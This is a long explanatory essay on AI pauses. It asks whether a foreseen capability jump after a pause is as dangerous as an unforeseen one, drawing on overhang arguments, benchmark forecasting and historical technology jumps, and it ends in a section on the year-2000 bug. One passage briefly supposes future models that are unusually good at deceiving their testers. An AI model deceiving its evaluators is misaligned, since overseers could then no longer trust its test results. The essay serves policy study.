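# Whether a foreseen capability jump after an AI pause is as dangerous as an unforeseen one

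## What a post-pause jump is and why it is feared

An AI pause is a binding halt to training AI models more capable than those that already exist. A company can impose one on itself, a government can impose one on the firms in its territory, or several governments can agree on one. During a pause, people can still use existing models, and researchers can still study them.

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, supported slowing down in some form but had no shared plan for doing so, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).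 A full halt has less support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate a longer international slowdown.

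Since the 2023 letter, critics of a pause have argued that chips and methods will keep improving while training is halted, so developers may make years of progress within a few months once the pause ends. They treat that jump as the same kind of danger as a sudden, unexpected leap in AI.

On a graph of the best model's capability over time, one line shows progress without a pause, rising by one step a month. A second line stays flat for a 24-month pause and then climbs steeply towards the first. This steep climb is the post-pause jump. It is possible when unused chips or methods have built up and created an overhang, which is the amount by which developers could quickly raise capabilities if allowed to.

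The steepness of the climb depends on the catch-up share, the fraction of the forgone progress that developers recover soon after the restart. If a pause lasts P months, the climb takes R months and the catch-up share is c, then progress during the climb runs at 1 + cP/R times the old pace. With a 24-month pause and a three-month climb, progress runs at nine times the old pace if catch-up is full (c = 1) and five times if it is half. If there is no catch-up, progress resumes where it left off, at the old pace.

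A discontinuity is a rise in capability far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time, whether or not anyone expected it. Three months of progress at nine times the old pace would be a discontinuity even if its date had been widely reported two years earlier.

Milder measures than a pause can leave an overhang too. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes "pacing", or choosing how fast development goes, from halting AI and resuming later in a worse position, which he thinks looks like a blunder. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a detailed version of pacing in which companies move computing power from capability research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a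 year. But a company could move those chips back on the day the cap lifted, so lifting it would create a smaller version of the same problem.

### The overhang argument

Two pieces from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological progress, set the argument out with some care, though neither accepts it whole. One is Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*; the other is Zach Stein-Perlman's contribution of the same year, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. Put as a chain of premises, it runs like this:

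1. The inputs to AI, above all chips, keep improving during the pause.
2. The pause ends abruptly and completely.
3. Developers can turn the stored-up inputs into capability quickly.
4. It is more dangerous to pass through a range of capability fast than to pass through it slowly.
5. The extra danger outweighs whatever safety the pause bought.

How much the inputs improve during a pause depends on what the pause covers. *We're not ready*, a post on pausing and responsible scaling, gives as the worst case a ban on large training runs that still allows better algorithms, improvements to finished models and new chip capacity. If such a ban ended, progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race could be more intense.

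*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this mechanism in an economic model of a single AI laboratory. The lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and its research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used for research. A lab that waits a year therefore has four times the computing power and does research twice as fast as at the outset. Working at full speed from the start, Gan's lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. By the same equations, a lab that waited a year and then returned to its usual allocation of computing power would take about 11 months, so the year's wait would delay its arrival by only about five months.

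The lab could also do something else with its new chips. Gan points out that after a year's wait it can retrace the original 18-month path, at the original pace, with an eighth of its computing power instead of a half, and give the rest to safety research. So an overhang permits a jump without compelling one, and the rules in force at the restart matter as much as the stock of chips. (The scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on estimates from data.)

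Stein-Perlman concentrates on the middle of the chain, arguing that a pause leads to unusually rapid progress later only if the policy suddenly ends or developers evade it, and only if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A restriction that lasts, or that regulators lift gradually, need not produce the steep rise. Heninger is more doubtful. He looked through several hundred graphs of other technologies and found almost nothing that resembles it, but he still counts the overhang as a plausible harm.

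People also stop at different points along the chain without saying so. The post *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, drafted in August 2023, separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. Granting that a jump would come and would be risky establishes only the weaker claim. The stronger claim also requires a side effect of the pause to outweigh its direct effect of delaying dangerous AI. This is true of some policies, but it has to be argued separately.

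### Surprise, time and racing

"A jump would be dangerous" bundles together harms that come about in different ways.

Surprise is dangerous because a company chooses its precautions according to what it thinks its models can do. If a model turns out much stronger, the company's security, limits on internet access and choice of tests are all out of date at once. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives a small example. After OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, it had time to pause its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests.

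A jump would also leave too little time for safety work, even if everyone knew exactly what was coming. Much of the work of making a model safe can't start until there is a model to work on. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) gives as the basic case for restraint that people need enough time with one generation of AI to make sure the next will not destroy them. He expects AI systems to do much of this research eventually, but thinks the amount of time they have will still matter. He also lists overhangs among the ways restraint can backfire, because the built-up progress could harm a civilization that has not adapted to it. Stein-Perlman adds that the months spent close to dangerous levels of capability are the most useful, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the dangers. A jump would shorten this period most.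 It would also give governments, auditors and the public less time to adapt to the technology, which they do largely by living with it.

Racing is the third harm. A developer that fears losing to a rival will test less and release sooner. 80,000 Hours describes how each week a company holds back, competitors can take its customers, investors and researchers with a better model. In 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A pause may make racing worse. If nobody may go beyond the best existing model but laggards may still train up to it, the leader's advantage shrinks, and more companies are level when the restart comes. A pause with different rules could instead protect the leader, as smaller firms fear. One researcher, who puts his institute's model about six months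 behind the leaders, told NPR in a report carried by WKAR that he expects an industry-wide freeze to give the market to whoever is ahead on the day it starts.

### What foresight can cover

People who foresee a jump might know its date, its size or the kind of new ability it will bring, but knowing one of these doesn't help much in predicting the others. If a law sets an expiry date for the pause, everyone knows when training may resume. People can also use chip counts and budgets to estimate roughly how much larger the next training runs could be. But they can't tell from either the date or the estimate whether the resulting models will be unusually good at, say, designing pathogens or deceiving their testers.

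A regulator that knows when development will restart can hire evaluators and book laboratory time, and if it also knows how large the jump will be, it can decide how strong security should be. To know which tests to write, it needs a forecast of the kind of ability the new model will have. Without that forecast, it could prepare for the wrong model even if it knew the exact date of the restart.

### Two comparisons

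Much of the disagreement about post-pause jumps comes from people comparing them with different things.

Suppose capability will rise by 27 steps in three months whether or not anyone knows beforehand. Foresight then looks almost entirely beneficial, because it gives people a chance to prepare for a rise of the same size and speed. The one complication is that rivals can also know when the pause will end, and may spend it preparing to advance as fast as they can once it does.

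Stein-Perlman makes a different comparison, between a jump and steady progress with no pause. He asks how much better it is to have two years' worth of progress over two years than to have no progress for two years and then all of it at once. The question doesn't depend on surprise, since the jump could be public knowledge from the first day of the pause.

A pause can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second because foreseeing the jump does not lengthen the climb. In the graph, researchers get a month with each new level of capability under steady progress before the next one arrives. In the three-month climb after a 24-month pause, with full catch-up, they get a little over three days. Announcing the restart date changes neither figure. In exchange, the pause gives researchers 24 more months to work on the old models, so the second comparison depends heavily on how useful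 that work is. Some critics think it is of little use because safety research needs strong models to study, and they therefore consider even a perfectly forecast jump a bad trade.

A pause may have an advantage even in this harder comparison. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* compares two worlds in which AI gains ten points of capability over ten periods. In one, it gains a point each period; in the other, it gains nothing for nine periods and all ten points in the last. Which path looks safer depends on the level at which AI becomes dangerous, which nobody knows. The steady path gives people time with the stronger models, but that makes it look safer only if danger begins near ten points. If danger begins at two, the steady path reaches it in the second period, while the pause delays it until the tenth.

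The same post questions how quickly the jump would happen. Many who want time with strong models also expect the last stretch before superhuman AI to be short, perhaps a couple of years, with or without a pause. In that case, a jump would shorten that time only if developers used up the overhang much faster, in months or a year at most. The post doubts that they could, because chips, research, infrastructure and trained staff would all have grown more slowly during the pause, and some of the work must be done in sequence. One reply argues that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs and leave most of these inputs growing nearly as before. Foreseeing the jump does not settle this disagreement about its size.

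So evidence that people cope better with sudden change when they have warning counts against the view that a post-pause jump is as dangerous as an unforeseen one, but much less against the view that it would be better to have no pause and no jump.

### Jumps without a pause

The steady line on the graph is an idealisation. Capabilities could jump even if AI development never paused, and probably with less warning.

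A new method could cause a jump. Heninger distinguishes this from overhang because the technology, not a policy, causes both the delay and the burst. In his example, most new generations of optical cable needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three to work at the same time, so progress stalled without any ban and then jumped back to its old trend. An AI technique that works only when several pieces are in place could behave the same way.

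AI that speeds up AI research could also cause a jump. In Gan's scenario, the strongest models do research ten times as fast as the first fully automated programmers on the same amount of computing power, so capability grows slowly at first and then quickly. People have discussed this possibility for years, so this kind of jump is foreseen, but its date and size are much less certain. 80,000 Hours reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as early as 2027.

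A company or state could also secretly train a much stronger model, and the rest of the world would find out only when it saw the effects. A pause does not remove this risk and may make it worse. Carlsmith notes that work on algorithms is harder to monitor than access to chips, and that as algorithms improve, any computing power that has escaped the restrictions yields more capability.

If a pause bans training runs but not research, a laboratory can also discover a new method during the pause without breaking any rules. Developers would then apply it on the first day of the restart, using all the chips they had saved. The date of that jump would have been public for years, but its size and the abilities it brought could surprise everyone outside the laboratory.

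## How well the size and the new abilities can be forecast

Forecasters can roughly estimate the size of a post-pause jump. Predicting particular new abilities is much harder, and some of the worst errors so far concern abilities that matter for safety.

### Estimating the size

Two simple models set the limits of the catch-up share. In the full catch-up model (a share of 1), what developers could achieve keeps rising along the old trend during the pause, and they return to that trend soon after the restart. In the resumption model (a share of 0), a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman, who set out both models for AI Impacts, thinks the truth is somewhere between them but says he doesn't know where.

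He does give reasons to expect less than full catch-up. Developers learn by doing, so a very large training run goes better if they did one a tenth the size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and data that help developers build the next model, and a pause interrupts this. Some improvements in method work only at large scale, so researchers may not find them while large runs are banned.

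If computing power doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's model, it doubles four times in a two-year pause and ends at 2⁴ = 16 times its starting level. This multiple depends heavily on the doubling time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate the multiple is about 11.

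The estimate needs a scale for capability, because a model with sixteen times the computing power is not sixteen times as capable. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which starts the period of fast growth in April 2024, gives about 15 points a year.

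At 14 to 15 points a year, developers would miss 28 to 30 points of progress in a two-year pause. If they caught up fully afterward, the jump would be close to the 31 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.6) and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (158.7). If they recovered only half of the missed progress, it would be 14 or 15 points.

Gains on the index are easier to picture as increases in the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this length as the human working time of tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that its capability scores predict this length fairly well, and that a year of progress at the usual pace multiplies it by about 7.6. Two years therefore multiply it by about 58.

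| Catch-up share after a two-year pause | Recovered points on the index | Past rise of about the same size | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | None |
| ½ | 14–15 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to o1 (December 2024) | About 8 times |
| 1 | 28–30 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | About 58 times |

These figures are calculated from past trends and are not anyone's forecast. They leave out the few points of ordinary progress that developers would make during the climb. The results depend heavily on the catch-up share. Halving it halves the points gained and cuts the growth in task length by a factor of more than seven.

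The upper figure also takes a lot for granted. It assumes that chip makers expand as fast as before although their largest customers can't train larger models, that researchers go on improving methods at the old rate, and that developers can use the saved-up chips well straight away. Ho and colleagues' work allows a rough separation of chips from methods. They model capability as

C = k ln F + b,

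where F is the computing power used to train the model, k is the gain from using more of it, and b is the quality of the methods. Their central estimates are 0.168 for k and a rise in b of about 0.3 a year. Comparing the same models on both scales suggests that one of their units is worth about 24 points on Epoch's index.

Sixteen times the computing power then adds 0.168 × ln 16, or about 0.47 units, which is 11 points. Two years of better methods add about 0.6 units, or 14 points. So a pause that froze methods but let chips accumulate would leave room for a jump of about 11 points, and one that froze neither would leave room for about 25. (That is a little below the 28 to 30 from the simple trend, which is good agreement for numbers this rough.)

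The figure for methods is by far the less certain of the two. Ho and colleagues derive k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly gain from methods at fixed computing power could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or between 5 and 24 points over two years.

### Why the average is smoother than its parts

Even a good estimate of the jump's size would give forecasters little information about what the new models could do. If a pause had begun in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a score of 162.5, full catch-up would take the best model to about 191. No model has scored near that, so nobody can observe what such a model is like.

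The way a single benchmark responds to rising capability explains much of the difficulty. In Ho and colleagues' model, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. Far below that point nearly every model gets close to nothing, and far above it nearly every model gets close to full marks.

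On a hypothetical benchmark with a steepness of 0.5 per index point, a model ten points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.7 per cent, a model four points below scores 12 per cent, and a model four points above scores 88 per cent. Most of the rise therefore happens within eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. For years before that, scores barely change. A full catch-up jump of 28 points could take models from failing nearly every question to passing nearly every one.

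Epoch AI explains that scores on a steep benchmark quickly approach the maximum after a small gain in general capability. The combined index can keep rising steadily because its benchmarks differ in difficulty, so at any moment some scores are near zero, some are climbing and some have reached the maximum. A model's strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks also partly cancel out. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves interpreting images.

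Such differences are small enough that one number still describes a model fairly well. A model's overall capability accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. But these percentages measure how well the formula fits existing scores. New benchmarks have few scores, mostly near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. This seriously limits the method's use in planning a restart, because the dangerous abilities that matter most are often ones that no model has yet shown.

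ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, shows how large the difference can be. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that the best score on the same standard set-up rose from 0.5 per cent at the benchmark's release in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September. The index rose at close to its usual pace over the same period.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored about 30 per cent. On Epoch's index, the newer model is 6.6 points ahead, which is almost exactly what five and a half months of ordinary progress would give, so someone who watched only the index would have noticed nothing unusual.

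An average can also show a speed-up that some abilities don't share. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a recent speed-up in four measures of progress and found one in three of them, which lean towards programming and mathematics. It did not find one in WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not aimed their recent training at that kind of problem. Which abilities jump most after a pause may therefore depend on what developers chose to train for.

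### Predicting abilities from scale

Researchers have tried to forecast particular abilities directly, with mixed results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report some of the more encouraging ones in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They gathered scores for thousands of openly available models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a curve showing the score a model could reach with a given amount of computing power, placed so that 98 per cent of models should fall on or below it. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the following three months.

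On four of the six benchmarks, at most about 4 per cent of the new models beat the curve, compared with the expected 2 per cent. This is good evidence that some abilities are predictable over a few months. It doesn't extend to a restart after a long pause, because Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only within the range of computing power that the earlier models had covered. The first large models after a pause would lie outside that range.

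Mathematics was the main exception, because the attainable score kept rising. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), could reach on a set of hard maths problems. It rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end. On a benchmark of broad knowledge, the best score rose from 15 to 52 per cent. These gains required no increase in model size, though some may have come from more computing power, because developers can train a small model for longer.

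As developers scale up training, a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way, but its performance on useful tasks often does not improve as regularly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, as models improved at predicting text, performance fell, rose and fell, varied too much to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. The last pattern is the most worrying for safety, because tests on small models would give no warning of the jump.

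Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. On three of them, the two studies found clearly different patterns, although both sets of researchers had trained models on some of the same text. On one commonsense quiz, performance went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. So a trend found in one laboratory may not hold in another. They acknowledge that better forecasting techniques might overcome these problems.

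*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict future scores from past ones, without assuming that every task follows the same kind of curve. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve method. The network also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data.

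An average error of two points is impressive and suggests that individual abilities are at least partly predictable. But a low average can hide a few large errors, which matter most for safety. The method also needs earlier scores to extrapolate from. If every model so far has failed at a task, those scores are presumably of little use for forecasting, and a pause prevents new ones from being collected.

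Data are even scarcer for the more realistic tests of what AI agents can do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested forecasting methods on past results and then applied them to three benchmarks, including RE-Bench, which measures the ability to do AI research. Only eight leading models had RE-Bench scores.

### The record of expert forecasts

Experts' forecasts of AI progress generally haven't been better than a simple extrapolation, even though experts can use knowledge that a fitted curve leaves out, such as which methods look promising in the laboratory. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on many kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the tournament's first 38 questions to resolve.

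Specialists and superforecasters gave low odds to what AI went on to achieve. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, specialists had put the probability of the actual outcome at 21 per cent and superforecasters at 9 per cent. For a general-knowledge benchmark, the figures were 25 and 7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

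Across all resolved questions, not just those on AI, individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still not beyond the trend rule. The same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times the true figure, so people can't fix the problem by assuming that technology always arrives sooner than experts think.

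A later panel's forecast was also too low. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed. The set of problems is small and changes over time, so the miss is less dramatic than it sounds. One reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, while earlier models had solved three between them.

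The panel has since made a forecast that can be checked at the end of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects models to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by then, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey.

A one-year survey gives a more favourable picture. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom expected AI to progress quickly:

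| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for research and mathematics were almost exactly right, and the one for software repair was somewhat too high, so forecasters do not always underestimate AI, even when scores rise very fast. The largest error was on hacking, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in such a sensitive area.

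The respondents also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give much practical help to people without expert training. They did better on OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, correctly judging an increase more likely than not. A handful of questions is too few to establish a firm rule, but the respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for AI research and mathematics and much too low for hacking and biological weapons, two of the areas regulators would most want to prepare for before a restart.

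### Two years and two months

Most of these surprises happened without any pause, including the change in trend that reasoning models brought in 2024 and the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026. A defender of pauses can fairly reply that new abilities are also hard to forecast when progress is steady. Developers who release a new model every two months don't know exactly what it will be able to do, and an ability can go from almost nothing to useful within one ordinary step.

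The reply shows that a pause does not create the problem, but not whether a pause makes it worse. That depends on how much less accurate forecasts become as they extrapolate further.

Epoch's index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Someone who extended the old rate from GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024 would have expected a score of about 144 two years later. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, so the forecast would have missed almost half of the rise. Over two months, the same mistake about the rate would have caused an error of just over one point, well within the uncertainty in a single model's score.

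April 2024 is an unfavourable date to extrapolate from, because the trend changed then. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from September 2024, another deliberately unfavourable date, and their forecast fell only slightly short over the next year. But someone deciding how long a pause should last cannot know whether the trend is about to change.

A trend can also be extended in more than one way. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight kinds of curve to past data and tested each on later results, up to 12 months ahead. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on three of the four measures. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that agree over six months may differ widely after two years, so the old trend to which developers would supposedly catch up is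 itself uncertain.

People can update their forecast throughout a pause, which is an advantage over an ordinary two-year forecast made once at the start. They can count new chips as they arrive and, if the rules allow research, try new methods on small models. By the last month, they should know much more about the inputs than they did at the beginning. But they will still have no large models that use those inputs, and the results on scaling show that small models are an unreliable guide to many abilities.

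Steady progress provides the missing evidence, because developers can test a real model after each two-month step and correct their expectations before the next. If the difficulties of dangerous tasks were spread evenly along the index, a jump of two years' progress would bring twelve times as many of them within reach as a two-month step would. The total by the end would be the same on either path, but before a jump people would have to predict all the new abilities from the same old models, and an error about one ability might carry over to others that depend on it.

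Developers could narrow the difference by training intermediate models after the restart, each slightly stronger than the last. They would need to work quickly, because each step would take about a week at the pace of the three-month climb described earlier.

Outsiders would also be slow to learn the size of the jump from published scores. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Under realistic conditions, it took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace, and it did not detect larger accelerations much sooner. When there was no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. A three-month climb could be nearly over before outsiders could tell from the index whether the catch-up share was closer to a half or to one. Developers watching their own training runs would probably know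 earlier.

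## Whether warning has led to preparation in other technologies

Forecasting a post-pause jump makes the jump safer only if people act on the forecast in time. No past case closely matches an AI pause, but several show how people responded to a warning and what it left out.

### Big jumps that people saw coming

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected sudden jumps in past technologies, from ships to superconductors, to help judge how likely one is in AI. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, a record might have stood at 600 units five years ago after rising by two units a year. A new device that reaches 800 would then bring 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

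The researchers looked at 38 trends and found 63 events that each advanced at least one trend by ten or more years of progress at once. Only ten events brought more than a century of progress at once on a trend regular enough for the break to be clear. The study also gives a figure of 39 for jumps of over a century, but that includes breaks from very irregular trends and counts an event once for each trend it disturbed. Of the 38 trends, 12 had a large, clear jump, but the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so that share is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

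By this measure, a post-pause jump would look small. If developers caught up fully in the three months after a 24-month pause, they would have made 27 months of progress in the 27 months since the last record, which is exactly on schedule. Even measured from the restart, they would be only two years ahead. The measure doesn't account for how long two years is in AI or how steep the climb would be, which are the reasons the jump is worrying.

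The ten large events still help distinguish a break in a trend from a surprise. Grace (2020) recounts each one in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | Years of earlier progress | Who knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | Unknown |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | The public |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 | The public |
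| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | 1,335 | The public |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | The German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | The public |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | The public |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 7,000 | A secret project, and Soviet spies |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | Governments, in outline |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | Nobody |

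Five of the ten were public projects. A newspaper had offered a large prize for the transatlantic flight, and the telegraph companies had to raise money openly. Nobody had kept the superconductor secret, but it surprised everyone because the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and the new material superconducted at over 90.

An advance can also cause excitement without being a large jump in performance. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition.

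The *Great Eastern* shows that public knowledge of a coming jump can prompt preparation but doesn't ensure that the preparation is adequate. Isambard Kingdom Brunel sketched the ship in 1852, at about six times the volume of any ship afloat, and builders laid the keel in 1854, so anyone interested had years to prepare for its size. The first launch attempt, in November 1857, left it stuck on the slipway, and it didn't reach the water until the end of January. Portland, Maine, built a special pier, but the owners sent the ship to New York. When a rock later tore open its outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repair.

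The worst mistake was about what the ship would be useful for. Brunel had designed it for the long voyage to Asia and Australia, a route that never had enough traffic to fill it, and it lost money on the Atlantic. It eventually proved useful for laying telegraph cables, including the second one in the table. So people knew the size of the jump almost exactly and the date roughly, but still misjudged the jump's practical effect.

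Advance knowledge of the atomic bomb was uneven. A few years before its use, even physicists didn't generally think such a weapon was possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet Americans were astonished to learn of it on 6 August 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Harry Truman did not know the project existed until he became president that April, although Stalin already knew about it through espionage, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*.

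Truman got a full briefing on 25 April and was then asked to set up a committee on the use of the bomb and its control after the war. He had a little over three months before Hiroshima. A rival government had known about the bomb for longer than Truman, who would have to decide what to do with it. If a jump in AI were kept secret, a rival government could again learn of it before the leader who has to decide how to respond.

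The size of the break also depended on the measure. The bomb was some 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram, but it may not have been an advance in cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts an early bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, against roughly $10,500 for TNT (both in 2014 dollars). The evidence on cost is weak, but someone tracking only cost could have missed the jump in explosive power.

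Jumps were easiest to foresee when a steadily improving technology had to pass a threshold before its improvements mattered. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then jumped by years' worth of improvement. Grace thinks that anyone comparing trends in rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted the missile jump in the same way. This approach would help people foresee a jump after an AI pause if they knew the AI equivalents of range and speed, but for many dangerous abilities they don't yet know the threshold.

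### Technologies that stopped and started again

None of this shows what happens when a technology is held back and then released. Heninger, whose search for AI Impacts came up earlier, looked for such cases. He searched the same collection of case studies and a database of 135 cost and production histories for clear trends that stopped and then caught up to the old trend line in a burst of growth. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the stop and whether better inputs had caused the burst. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

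Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry elsewhere, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, someone put one in a car, and records rose very quickly for about two years before stalling again just short of the old trend.

US Prohibition seemed like a natural test because manufacturing in general improved while the ban was in force, from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger couldn't find usable figures for the cost of producing alcohol before and after. People drank less after the ban than before it, which at least doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

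He suggests several reasons why surges are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave during it, and the banned technology's inputs improve more slowly if it accounted for much of the demand for them. The last reason applies to AI chips but not to jet engines, because record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for those engines.

The main criticism of this search is that important technologies are rarely halted from outside. One reader made this point and argued that a surge would be very likely if such a halt did happen. The objection is strong, because most of the several hundred graphs contain no imposed halt and so can't show whether one leads to a surge. The useful sample is perhaps a handful of cases, one of which partly fits.

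The same reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as another example. The treaties restricted warship construction while aircraft kept improving, and after they lapsed the United States built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers. Heninger found the naval tonnage figures too unreliable to use. He also thought that the size of a navy mostly reflects the international situation, and the United States was by then at war.

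The first Atlantic flight may also belong on the list. A newspaper suspended its prize for the crossing during the First World War, aircraft improved enormously, and the winners crossed in a modified bomber soon after the competition resumed. But aircraft development had continued while the contest was suspended, and much of the improvement was due to the war.

Heninger's result is therefore a reason not to assume full catch-up after an AI pause. It is only weak evidence that catch-up would be small, and it provides no evidence about whether people would be ready.

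### The year-2000 computer bug

Few technical problems have had a better-known date than the year 2000 bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Specialists had pointed this out since the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the second half of the 1990s, when the date was close enough to worry their managers.

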